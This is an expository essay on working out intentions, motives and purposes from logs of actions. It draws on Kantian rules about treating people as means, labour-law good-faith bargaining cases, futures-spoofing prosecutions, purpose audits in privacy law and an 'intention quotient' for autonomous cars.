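Bob's only goal is *celia_happy*. Alice's happiness affects Alice and causes that goal, so he treats her as a means. None of his goals affects her, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the rule forbids the gift. If Bob adds *alice_happy* to his goals, the rule permits the gift, even though the whole trace, including the flowers and the two smiles, stays the same.

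### The trolley under both readings

In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the trolley case, five people are on the main track and a sixth is on the side track. If the agent pulls the lever, persons 1 to 5 survive and person 6 dies:

survive1 := pull, …, survive5 := pull

survive6 := ¬pull

The agent's goals are *survive1* to *survive5*. Each person's survival affects that person positively, and each death affects the person who dies negatively.

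Under Reading 1, the checker makes *survive6* true while leaving the lever pulled. The five still survive, so the sixth person's death doesn't cause any of the goals, and pulling the lever doesn't treat him as a means. The five count as means in a trivial way, because their survival affects them and is itself a goal, but they also count as ends, so the rule permits pulling the lever.

Under Reading 2, the checker only has to determine whether pulling the lever causes something that affects the sixth person. It does, because he would have survived otherwise. He is therefore a means. No goal benefits him, so he isn't an end, and the rule forbids pulling the lever.

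Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "using" someone. Reading 2 may be closer to what some expect of a Kantian ethics, which is consideration for everyone an act directly affects. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice to the modeller.

Neither reading requires Bob to rescue Alice when she is drowning, because he isn't using her if he walks on. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a *meritorious principle* for Kant's wider duties, which requires the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most patients. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits her and walking on has no goal, so Bob must rescue her.

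The result for walking on also depends on how the modeller writes the equation. Lindner and Bentzen use this one:

drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue

If someone intervenes to make *refrain* false, *rescue* is still false and Alice still drowns, so refraining doesn't cause her death. A modeller could just as well write:

drown := accident ∧ refrain

Bob always does exactly one of the two, so both equations predict the same outcome whatever he chooses. But under the second equation, refraining causes the drowning, so Reading 2 forbids refraining even without the meritorious principle.

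### What the models leave out

Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their rule is demanding. It requires a passenger's goals to include the taxi driver's earnings. The gangster would therefore break the rule when he buys his coffee, but so would a tired commuter who pays without thinking about the seller. On most accounts philosophers have proposed, the commuter does not use the seller merely as a means, because she would never rob anyone.

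The definitions also don't mention consent. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, amputation harms Bob but is done to keep him alive. The rule permits it, though they note that double effect, strictly speaking, never allows a harmful means. The rule would also permit a surgeon to amputate a patient's leg against his will, because the effects and the goal would be the same. O'Neill and Kleingeld would both ask whether the patient had agreed.

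Lindner and Bentzen report that their system can't handle one of Kant's own cases. Bob could become a great artist, but he would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thinks Bob has a duty to develop his talents. In the model, enjoying life and making art both have goals that benefit Bob, so the rule permits both, and the meritorious principle doesn't favour either because each benefits one person. Adding an audience would make the principle favour art, but for the wrong reason, since Kant considers this a duty to oneself.

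The difficulty comes from what Kant means by an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humanity is partly a limit on what people may do in pursuit of their other ends, and partly something to cultivate, as a pianist cultivates her playing. The duty to develop one's talents comes from the second part. Lindner and Bentzen say it isn't clear to them what advancing humanity involves beyond happiness, and their models record only whether something affects a person for better or worse.

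### What a log can contain

Whether a person is used merely as a means depends partly on events, such as the person giving consent. If a hospital robot may photograph patients only after they consent, a monitor can check the formula ¬photograph W consent, just as it checked for permission to enter the ward.

Lies and threats also leave evidence, though it is less complete. A log can prove that the robot told a patient its camera was off while the camera was on, but proving a lie also requires evidence that the robot had the correct information. A false promise is even harder to prove, because a dishonest borrower and an honest one who later loses his job can both make the promise and fail to pay. O'Neill admits that it is often hard to say at what point ordinary political or commercial bargaining becomes coercive. In a famine, what looks like a normal sale may be coercive because one party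 is desperate.

A recording would capture the salesman's threat, but whether the threat matters depends on whose point of view one takes. If an agent avoids mere use whenever the other person gives voluntary, informed consent, the salesman did not merely use the office manager, because she agreed freely. If the agent must also have good reason to believe that the consent is voluntary, he did merely use her, because he thought he had forced her. The recording isn't enough to establish what either of them believed.

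A log can include an agent's own statements of its intentions. O'Neill warns that Kant's formula applies to the intention on which someone acts, not to a "prettified version" of it. Her example is a couple who practise neither celibacy nor contraception and insist that they never meant to have more children. An observer who knows the predictable results of an act can reject a stated intention that ignores them, but still has to work out the real intention.

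An agent's readiness to hold back is a disposition, not an event. Someone could distinguish the gangster from an ordinary customer by leaving the till open and the shop empty. A security camera would spoil the test, because fear of arrest might restrain the gangster as effectively as conscience restrains the customer, and the difference matters to both Parfit and Kleingeld. Even the agent's whole policy may not be enough if it covers only situations that can arise in its present environment, because the choice that matters, like the one about Blue's second finger, may not arise there. A designer might prefer to avoid the problem, for instance by training an agent so that it gains nothing by influencing a person.

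Regard for someone as an end is an attitude, and Lindner and Bentzen represent it as an entry in the agent's list of goals. If Bob were a robot, an inspector could look for *alice_happy* in that list, but would then have to check that the entry affects what Bob does, for example by seeing whether he still brings Alice flowers when Celia is away. Even if he does, he could want Alice to be happy and still lie to her for her own good, which a Kantian would hardly call treating her as an end.

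## Motive and good faith

An inspector who finds *alice_happy* among Bob's goals knows what Bob wants, but not his motive for wanting it. Bob may love Alice, or he may like to think of himself as generous. Most rules of good faith concern what the agent believes and what it is trying to do, though people often describe them as rules about motives.

### Two accountants

Ruth and Karl are accountants at different firms, and each discovers that a colleague has been stealing. Each sends the bank statements to the police and testifies at the trial, so that the thief will go to prison. Ruth wants this because she thinks the thief deserves it. Karl wants it because he has hated his colleague for years. Their ends and means are the same, and only their motives differ.

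The example works only if Karl wants the prison sentence for its own sake. If he hopes to get the thief's job, the sentence is a means to that further end. A lawyer might still call the job his motive, in the looser sense that Güver describes. Anyone who has the complete plan can find an objective of that kind in it, but not hatred, which isn't a step in the plan.

Mill thought the tyrant's intention made his rescue a different act, but he would judge these two reports alike. In *Utilitarianism* he writes that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or hopes to be paid. By this reasoning, Karl's hatred may lower our opinion of him without changing our judgment of what he did.

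The philosopher Steven Sverdlik disagrees, arguing in *Motive and Rightness* (2011) that a motive sometimes determines whether an action is right or wrong. He thinks consequentialism, the family of theories in which an action's rightness depends on its results, can explain this better than Kantian ethics or virtue ethics.

Discrimination is a natural test. Two landlords each turn down a woman and let the flat to someone with the same income. The first landlord had met the other applicant earlier, while the second feels contempt for the rejected woman's race. Many people would say that only the second landlord wrongs the woman he rejects, and that his contempt makes the rejection wrong. A follower of Mill could reply that the second landlord also has a different intention, to keep people of her race out. If so, his treatment of later applicants should reveal it, unless he never lets the flat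 again.

A motive is harder to recover than an intention because even the complete plan may not contain it. Lindner and colleagues' planning models, like belief-desire-intention programs, list an agent's goals but not its reasons for wanting them. If Ruth and Karl wrote out everything they meant to do, their plans would be the same.

To tell them apart, an observer would have to know how each came to have such an end. Ruth would presumably report a thief she liked, and Karl might want his colleague in prison for something trivial. Asking them may not help, because people can be wrong about their own motives. Karl may sincerely believe he acted out of a sense of justice, and he may be partly right.

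### Honest belief and outside standards

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have adopted for sales and other commercial dealings, defines good faith in section 1-201 as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". The Montana statute uses nearly the same wording. An earlier version of the Code's definition required only honesty in fact, and the drafters added the standards in 2001.

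Honesty in fact depends on the agent's state of mind. Someone who buys a stolen painting believing that the seller owns it is honest, however foolish the belief. Commercial standards depend on how people in the trade treat one another, so the foolish buyer may fail to meet them. A dealer who knows that the painting is stolen is dishonest, even if the dealer follows every custom of the trade.

Suppose a contract lets a crisp manufacturer refuse any potatoes that don't satisfy it. The market price halves, and the manufacturer refuses the next load and buys elsewhere. The refusal was honest if the potatoes really were unsatisfactory, but not if the manufacturer only wanted cheaper ones. The log contains the same fall in price, refusal and new purchase either way.

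The outside standard is easier to check. If the custom is to fry a sample before refusing a load, then for each load a monitor can apply the formula

¬refuse W sample_fried

which has the same form as the rule about entering a hospital ward. Someone first has to establish that this is the custom, and a manufacturer that fries a sample and then lies about the result will satisfy the formula. Neither part of the definition asks about motive in the narrow sense. It doesn't matter whether the manufacturer wanted cheap potatoes out of greed or to save its workers' jobs.

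### Thirteen meetings at the Atlanta Hilton

The US National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith about wages, but it doesn't oblige either side to make a concession. An employer who says no at every meeting may therefore be obeying the law, if it wants a contract on its own terms, or breaking it, if it attends only to prevent any contract at all. Labour lawyers call the second practice surface bargaining.

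In *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (Dotson, Hunter and Dennis, 1984), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, had to decide between these descriptions in a dispute between a hotel and a union. In May 1983 the hotel's spokesman called the union's proposals excessive, rejected them "categorically" and asked for a one-year extension of the old contract. He also spent about 45 minutes discussing the state of the economy. The hotel repeated its request at meeting after meeting. In October it offered a raise of 20 cents an hour, to start the following May. When the union's negotiator said he saw no change in the hotel's position, the spokesman answered, "Well, that fulfills our obligation."

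An administrative law judge concluded that the hotel had no serious intention of reaching common ground. The Board reversed his decision and dismissed the complaint. Nobody disputed the facts, so the judge and the Board drew opposite conclusions about the hotel's purpose from essentially the same record.

Dotson and colleagues list seven kinds of conduct that earlier decisions had treated as signs of bad faith. Most of them suggest a trace rule, though the rule never covers quite the same ground:

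| Sign of bad faith | A possible trace rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing pay or conditions unilaterally | no change to a subject under negotiation before consulting the union | whether the consultation was only a formality |
| Withdrawing provisions already agreed | once both sides agree on a provision, neither withdraws it | whether new circumstances justified the withdrawal |
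| Bypassing the union | no offers to employees except through the union | which conversations with employees count as offers |
| Sending a negotiator without enough authority | every negotiator has written authority to agree terms | how much authority is enough |
| Scheduling meetings arbitrarily | a meeting within 14 days of each request | whether a longer delay had a good reason |
| Delaying tactics | a reply to each proposal by a fixed deadline | whether a party that meets the deadline is still playing for time |
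| Unreasonable demands | none, without a standard for what is reasonable | whether the demand is meant to be refused |

Dotson and colleagues found none of these signs at the Hilton. They gave the hotel credit for attending 13 sessions, offering 20 cents, having bargained successfully with the union before and agreeing in principle to a proposal on sick leave.

The Board judges the employer's conduct as a whole rather than adding up the signs. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Almeida Bus Lines, Inc.* (1964), the First Circuit described the question as whether a negotiator came with "a fair mind and a sincere purpose to find a basis of agreement". If the conduct as a whole meets that description, a few contrary acts or remarks don't undermine the finding of good faith. A monitor that reported bad faith at the first suspicious act would therefore apply a stricter rule than the court's.

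For unilateral changes, however, the law comes close to a plain trace rule. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), an employer changed working conditions while it was still negotiating them with the union. The Board found a violation, though it expressly declined to find that the employer's conduct as a whole showed bad faith. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Brennan, agreed that there was a violation because the employer had made the changes without first consulting the union.

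The law treats some claims about money in a similar way. Bargaining in good faith requires honest claims, but the Board can't directly observe whether an employer believes that it can't afford a pay rise. Under a 1956 Supreme Court decision, an employer that makes this claim may have to produce evidence for it. The Hilton's union relied on this rule when it asked to see the hotel's accounts. Dotson and colleagues held that the hotel could refuse because it had only said that it was unwilling to pay more, not that it was unable to.

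In practice, the Board's verdict depends on the evidence in front of it, whatever the employer's private motive was. This resembles the approximate norms that Alechina and colleagues construct for monitors with limited information, except that the Board can gather more evidence by calling witnesses and reading the employer's letters.

### Orders that a trader intends to cancel

US law defines spoofing in futures markets by the trader's intent. A futures contract is a binding agreement to buy or sell something, such as copper, at a set price on a set date. Traders place bids to buy and offers to sell, and they may cancel an order before someone accepts it. In 2010 Congress banned spoofing, which the statute defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

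Legally, whether an order is spoofing depends on what the trader intended when he placed it. A log of an order and its cancellation doesn't prove spoofing, because the trader may have changed his mind. A completed trade doesn't disprove it either, because someone may accept the order before the spoofer can cancel it.

Michael Coscia traded with computer programs that he had commissioned. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, upheld his conviction for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and describes one round of his trading in copper futures, with prices as the exchange quotes them:

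| Stage | Small order | Large orders on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | sell 5 contracts at 32755, above the market price | buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | the price rises and the 5 contracts sell at 32755 |
| Buy back | buy 5 contracts at 32750 | sell 184 contracts in all, at 32770 and then 32765 | the price falls, Coscia gets 5 contracts at 32750, and the program cancels the large orders |

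The large bids made demand look high, and the large offers made supply look plentiful. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second and earned the smallest possible price difference on five contracts. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made him $1.4 million.

A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, where Coscia also used the programs, testified about how many of his orders led to trades there:

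| | Orders placed | Share that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 6,782 | about 52% |
| Large orders | 24,814 | 0.5% |

A small order was therefore about 100 times as likely to trade as a large one. The director said most traders place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Of the traders his team examined in that period, only Coscia cancelled small orders at one rate and large orders at a completely different one.

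These figures make coincidence very unlikely, but they don't rule out an innocent reason for cancelling. If an honest trader had an even chance of changing his mind about a large order just after his small order traded, the chance of this happening 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. That calculation assumes each decision is independent, whereas a trader with a standing innocent reason for cancelling would produce the same pattern every time, however long the log.

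Coscia offered a reason of this kind. He testified that he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, and that cancelling the large orders reduced his risk. His lawyer told the jury that the orders were real and that anyone could have accepted them.

Evidence about the programs' design made this hard to believe. Jeremiah Park, who wrote them, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

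- a set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds;
- someone had accepted part of a large order;
- the small order had traded completely.

Someone who wants to sell 50 contracts should be pleased when the first ten sell, but Coscia's programs then withdrew the other 40. The condition about the small order is also revealing, because it made the large order's cancellation depend on whether a trade in the opposite direction succeeded. The log records the cancellations, and the program also specifies what would have happened to the other large orders if someone had accepted part of them. The jury therefore had evidence of Coscia's policy and, from Park, of its purpose.

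### Traders without a program

Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak traded precious metals at the bank JPMorgan and entered their orders by hand, so there was no code to examine. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States v. Michael Nowak*, upheld their convictions. In 100 episodes that the prosecution selected, the contrast between their orders was even sharper than in Coscia's case:

| | Contracts traded in the alleged spoof orders | Contracts traded in the genuine orders |
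|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0.18% | 79.11% |
| Nowak | 0.22% | 90.11% |

The two traders didn't seriously dispute the pattern, but argued that it was consistent with innocent trading. Three former colleagues, who had themselves admitted to spoofing, told the jury that the trading wasn't innocent. One said that Smith had told him that "size moves the market". Another had seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen when someone accepted one of his large orders.

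Smith's anger is good evidence of intention because, as Bratman says, agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed. A trader who wanted to sell would count a sale as a success. The traders' own statements were less reliable. Before a compliance review, Nowak told a colleague to remember that they had intended to trade every order they placed. But the colleagues were cooperating with the authorities, so they had a reason to help the prosecution.

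Smith and Nowak also argued that they had intended to cancel only if their genuine order traded first, and that a conditional intention wasn't enough. The trial judge had told the jury that spoofing requires an unconditional purpose to cancel, and the jury still convicted them. Kirsch adds that a spoofer naturally waits for his genuine order to trade before cancelling the other one. The test is whether he placed that other order to move the price rather than to trade. The order's role in the trader's plan is therefore decisive, as a harm's role in the agent's plan is under the doctrine of double effect.

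The appeal also shows that legal proof is much weaker than a formal guarantee. Bulling and colleagues' monitor reports a violation only if every run consistent with its observations is a violation. Smith and Nowak in effect asked for that standard when they said that the evidence was equally consistent with innocence. Kirsch replies that the existence of innocent explanations didn't "require a jury to believe them". A jury has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, which is demanding, but it can still convict when an innocent explanation is possible but unreasonable. The appeals court then asks only whether any rational jury could have reached the verdict. The jurors deliberated for a week and reported that they were deadlocked before they agreed to convict.

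A third trader, Christopher Jordan, had a separate trial for wire fraud and joined the appeal. He admitted to the FBI that he had placed orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead the market, but said that he "did not think what he was doing was wrong". He wanted the judge to tell the jury that good faith would clear him. Kirsch held that the instruction was unnecessary, because proving an intent to defraud already means disproving good faith. Jordan would have had a defence if he had honestly believed the orders were genuine, but not if he only believed that deceptive orders were acceptable.

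### Patterns without a confession

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, brought a case in 2023 that relied more heavily on patterns. It accused Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm, and its chief executive of spoofing across hundreds of trades. When the chief executive entered the suspected orders, they made up, on average, more than 80% of the volume on offer or in demand at their price. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) reports the defendants' answer that no documents supported the accusation and that it relied mainly on an economist's testimony. They also said the orders were indistinguishable from their own ordinary orders and from those of other traders.

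In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently. No court ruled on the defendants' argument, so the outcome doesn't establish that a pattern of orders isn't enough to prove intent. But if the orders were indistinguishable from honest ones, more order data could not have helped to prove it.

An investigator may also need logs from more than one market. Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026) describes a settlement with a trader who allegedly placed deceptive orders on about 50 occasions in 2019. The orders were mainly in one kind of US Treasury bond futures, and the trader allegedly profited from positions in related futures and in Treasury securities. A log of the first market alone would contain large, cancelled orders but no sign of their purpose.

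The CFTC is still considering how its rules apply to artificial intelligence. In May 2026 its chair, Michael Selig, said the agency might introduce rules on how exchanges and other regulated firms use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). The agenda for a public forum on 28 October 2026 includes whether and how the existing rules apply when autonomous agents trade on someone's behalf (EconoTimes, 2026, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*).

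Coscia told a programmer what he wanted, and the programmer wrote conditions that a court could read. A trading program that learns by trial and error might find that large orders followed by quick cancellations are profitable, without anyone having requested decoy orders. Some lawyers would drop intent from the rules for such systems. If the rules kept intent, an investigator would have the order log and a trained network, but no designer who could testify to the purpose of the large orders.

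## Inferring purpose from a log of actions

An investigator who has a log, but no programmer or colleague to question, can ask whether someone with a given purpose would have acted as the log records. Privacy officers often face this question. Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospital employees may use a patient's medical information for purposes such as treatment and billing, but not for gossip. Yahoo similarly told its email users that it did not use the content of their stored messages for marketing.

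*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of rule about purpose. HIPAA has an exclusivity rule, which allows employees to use information only for listed purposes. Yahoo had a prohibitive rule, which barred it from using users' messages for marketing but allowed other uses.

Earlier software enforced such rules with labels. One method labels records and job roles with purposes, and lets employees open a record when the two match. A physician whose role is treatment can then open any treatment record, even to gossip about it. Another method lists approved sequences of actions for each purpose. Both methods rely on someone's intuition about what an action is for. Tschantz and colleagues wanted a definition of purpose that an auditor could use in calculations.

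### Planning for a purpose

They define an action as being for a purpose if the agent chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose. They model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process and each purpose p as a reward function, where r^p(s,a) measures how well action a in state s serves p. An agent that plans only for p follows an optimal policy, one with the highest expected total reward from every state, where future rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

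Some optimal policies still contain pointless actions. After making a diagnosis, a physician could keep sending the patient's record to a specialist forever and still be following an optimal policy, because there is no reward left to delay. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which earns nothing and ends the agent's activity. They discard an optimal policy if another optimal policy differs from it only by stopping sooner in one or more cases. The remaining policies are *non-redundant*.

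An action can be non-redundant without being necessary. If a physician can reach a diagnosis either by consulting a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan, neither is necessary, but whichever he chooses is for the purpose of diagnosis. An action can also be for a purpose it never achieves, as when the specialist finds nothing.

To see whether people use the word "purpose" this way, Tschantz and colleagues ran an online survey and analysed the answers of 187 people. Each participant read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital allows this only for the purpose of treating the patient. Participants then said whether the case worker had obeyed the rule:

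| The case worker's goal | The specialist's treatment | "Obeyed" | "Did not obey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat the patient | succeeds | 97% | 2% |
| treat the patient | fails | 95% | 4% |
| reduce the hospital's costs | succeeds | 24% | 71% |
| reduce the hospital's costs | fails | 17% | 79% |

Most participants judged the same act by the plan behind it rather than by its result. They learned the plan from the story, which may have prompted them to think about plans at all. An auditor usually isn't told the plan.

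### The physician and the X-ray

In the main example from Tschantz and colleagues, a hospital physician also owns a private practice with a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. He takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to his practice. Hospital rules allow this only for treatment, and an auditor suspects he did it for profit.

The auditor's model has these actions and rewards:

| Situation | Action | Result | Reward for treatment | Reward for profit |
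|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient arrives | take an X-ray | the problem is clear (0.9) or unclear (0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| The problem is clear | diagnose | finished | 12 | 0 |
| The problem is clear | send the record | the problem is still clear | 0 | 9 |
| The problem is unclear | send the record | the outside test finds the problem (0.8) or doesn't (0.2) | 0 | 9 |
| The record has come back and the problem is clear | diagnose | finished | 12 | 0 |

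Suppose γ is 0.9. If the problem is clear from the X-ray, diagnosing now is worth 12 for treatment, while sending the record first delays the diagnosis and reduces that value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If the problem is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and stopping is worth nothing. So a physician who plans only for treatment sends the record exactly when the problem is unclear. The same holds for any γ between 0 and 1.

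Suppose the log records a clear X-ray, then a referral, then a diagnosis. No optimal policy for treatment produces this sequence, so the auditor concludes that the physician broke the rule. If the X-ray was unclear, a physician planning for treatment would have made the same referral, so the auditor can't conclude anything, because the physician may still have wanted the money.

Tschantz and colleagues also claim that the same full policy, sending the record only when the problem is unclear, is optimal for profit. Their rewards contradict this. When the problem is clear, a physician who cares only about profit gets 9 for sending the record and nothing for diagnosing. From the start, sending it only when the problem is unclear is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81, while always sending it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Under their definition, he wouldn't make the final diagnosis either, since it earns him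 nothing.

Their broader point still holds if the log ends just after a necessary referral. By then, a physician acting for treatment and one acting for profit have both taken the X-ray, found the problem unclear and sent the record.

With different payments, even the full policies for the two purposes would match. Suppose an insurer pays for the outside test only when the X-ray was unclear, and the physician also earns a fee of 1 for each diagnosis. He then earns most by diagnosing at once when the problem is clear, for a fee of 1 instead of a delayed fee worth 0.9, and by sending the record when it is unclear. This is also the best policy for treatment, so an observer could not tell which purpose he had, even with a longer log or full knowledge of his policy.

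### What an audit can establish

For the general test, Tschantz and colleagues define nbehv(r^p) as the set of finite traces that an agent could leave while following a non-redundant optimal policy for p. A log may omit some of what happened, so they write log⁻¹(ℓ) for the set of traces that could have produced the log ℓ. The auditor checks whether these sets have anything in common:

log⁻¹(ℓ) ∩ nbehv(r^p) = ∅

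Bulling and colleagues give a condition of the same form for detecting a violation with an imperfect monitor. If the hospital's log records the referral but not what the X-ray showed, log⁻¹(ℓ) contains both a necessary and an unnecessary referral. The necessary one is consistent with treatment, so the auditor can't prove a violation.

A program can run the check on a complete log one step at a time. It first calculates the best value achievable from each state when planning for p. It then searches the log for a step that is impossible in the model, an action worth less than the best one available, or an action other than Stop that is worth nothing. If it finds any of these, the intersection is empty.

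What the auditor may conclude depends on the rule:

| Rule | The log does not fit p | The log fits p |
|---|---|---|
| only for p | the agent broke the rule | no conclusion |
| not for p | the agent obeyed the rule | no conclusion |

An audit can therefore refute the claim that a referral was only for treatment, and it can confirm that a referral was not for profit. It can never confirm that a referral was only for treatment or that it was for profit, because a log that fits one purpose may also fit another.

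Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an exclusivity rule, but they don't think this matters much, because a physician whose behaviour is consistent with treatment is at least "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That may be enough for a hospital, but it can't be enough for someone applying double effect or Kant's formula.

A physician with an innocent explanation of this kind has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". They advise auditors to skip such cases and look for logs that fit a forbidden purpose and none of the allowed ones. Their earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), adds that this problem justifies rules against conflicts of interest. A hospital could forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require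 a second opinion first. A monitor can check either rule from a log, but the ban also prevents some referrals that would help patients.

*Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks an incomplete log against a formal version of a privacy law. The algorithm checks conditions about time automatically and returns those about purposes and beliefs as a "residual policy", which someone has to check by other means. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, instead use a first-order temporal logic to state rules about purpose and enforce them while the system runs. If the formulas refer only to what happens in the trace, they will give the same result for two physicians with the same trace, whatever their purposes.

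An organisation can also run the audit on made-up logs to learn in advance what a rule allows. Tschantz and colleagues did this for a regional store of medical records that physicians may read only for treatment. Reading a record helps only if that patient later comes in, while studying the medical literature helps every patient. When a physician had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a given patient next, reading the record had to improve that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would for the rule to allow it. Managers could simply tell physicians not to read a record without some reason to expect the patient.

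These calculations slow down as the model grows. With 1,088 states, a single audit took 1.3 to 27 seconds on a small laptop. With 16,250 states, it took from about four minutes to 70 minutes.

### Mixed purposes and imperfect planners

The audit assumes that the agent has a single purpose. Suppose the physician wants both to treat the patient and to make money, and adds the two rewards together. If the problem is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12 to him, while sending the record first is worth 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 19.8. So he makes an unnecessary referral and then a diagnosis.

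An auditor checking "only for treatment" would catch someone who made a referral partly for money and then made the diagnosis. But an auditor checking "not for profit" would wrongly clear him, because someone who wanted only money would not have gone on to make the diagnosis. If the log ended just after the referral, the second check would be inconclusive. So an audit can confirm "not for p" only if the agent doesn't combine p with other purposes.

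The 2011 report also suggests that the auditor look more closely when an agent's actions don't fit any allowed purpose but do serve a forbidden one to some degree. This check would flag the unnecessary referral, since it earned the physician 9.

An action's purpose is harder to identify when the agent has several purposes. One possible test is to count a purpose as a reason for the action if the agent would have acted differently without it. Tschantz and colleagues try this test on a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would drive to either event alone because driving is cheaper, but he doesn't have time to drive to both, so he flies to both. He would not have taken either flight if he had only one event to attend. By this test, each flight is therefore for both purposes, and the conference in Washington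 should pay for his flight to New York. The researchers find this counterintuitive and leave the problem open.

Tschantz and colleagues think that purposes are easier to separate when an agent considers them one after another. Suppose Yahoo has promised not to contact children for marketing. It renames its games site because the new name will be easier to market, and then tells all its users, including children, to update their bookmarks. They conclude that Yahoo kept its promise, because it chose the name for marketing but then contacted the children for customer service. An auditor would need to know the order in which Yahoo made its decisions, which a log of the messages doesn't contain.

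The audit also assumes perfect planning. A tired physician might overlook a fracture that is plain on the X-ray and send the record in good faith. The auditor's model would classify the problem as clear and the referral as a violation. Human error thus leads to false accusations under an exclusivity rule. It can also hide violations of a prohibitive rule, because a physician who pursues profit clumsily doesn't fit the best plan for profit. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) instead uses partially observable models, which represent the information an agent has. These may help with a physician who lacks information, but not with one who plans badly.

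### The intention quotient

A graded measure can allow for imperfect planning better than a test of whether every action is optimal. Cano Córdoba and colleagues developed one for investigating accidents. The investigator chooses an event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and measures how close the car's policy comes to making that event as likely as possible.

For each state s on the trace, a model checker calculates three probabilities that the event will eventually happen. P_max(s) is the probability under the policy most likely to cause it, P_min(s) is the probability under the policy least likely to cause it, and P_π(s) is the probability under the agent's own policy π. The *scope of agency* is how much difference the agent could make:

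σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

The *intention quotient* is the agent's position within that range:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

Suppose a car would cause a collision with probability 0.6 under the most dangerous driving, 0.1 under the most careful driving, and 0.5 under its own policy. The scope of agency is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the intention quotient is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8.

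For a whole trace, the scope of agency is the average of σ(s) over its states. The intention quotient is an average of ρ(s) in which each state counts in proportion to σ(s), so that moments when the agent could do little also count for little. Since σ(s) × ρ(s) equals P_π(s) − P_min(s), this average simplifies to:

ρ(trace) = Σ (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / Σ (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required a scope of agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They then counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence that the agent intended the event, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence that it didn't.

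In the simulated accident, a car is driving on a slippery road and a parked truck blocks its view of a crosswalk. A pedestrian steps out, and the car hits them. The model has about 120,000 states. On this trace the quotient was 0.73, just below the threshold, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, meaning that even a well-meaning driver could have done little to avoid the collision. The trace therefore didn't support a conclusion.

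The method then generates similar traces, five at a time. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. As they added traces, both measures rose:

| Number of traces | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

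With 21 traces, the original and 20 variations, they found evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. The computation took a little over five minutes. They then compared this car with two others in the same scenario:

| Car | Number of traces | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original car | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence that it intended the collision |
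| A second car | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | no conclusion |
| A third car | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence that it did not intend the collision |

More traces didn't help with the second car, because its quotient stayed near 0.53, well between the thresholds.

The analysis starts from a trace, but the investigator also needs the agent's policy to calculate P_π, and a correct model of the environment to calculate all three probabilities. If the car runs on a neural network, someone first has to translate the network into a policy for that model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also don't model what the agent believes, which is one reason they claim to find only evidence of intention.

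The result also depends on which policies are used for comparison. The researchers excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Suppose a careful car has a 0.2 chance of a collision, and the remaining policies range from 0.1 to 0.6. Its quotient is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which is evidence that it didn't intend to hit anyone. If the comparison also includes a car that never moves and never hits anyone, the quotient rises to 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, which is no longer evidence of this.

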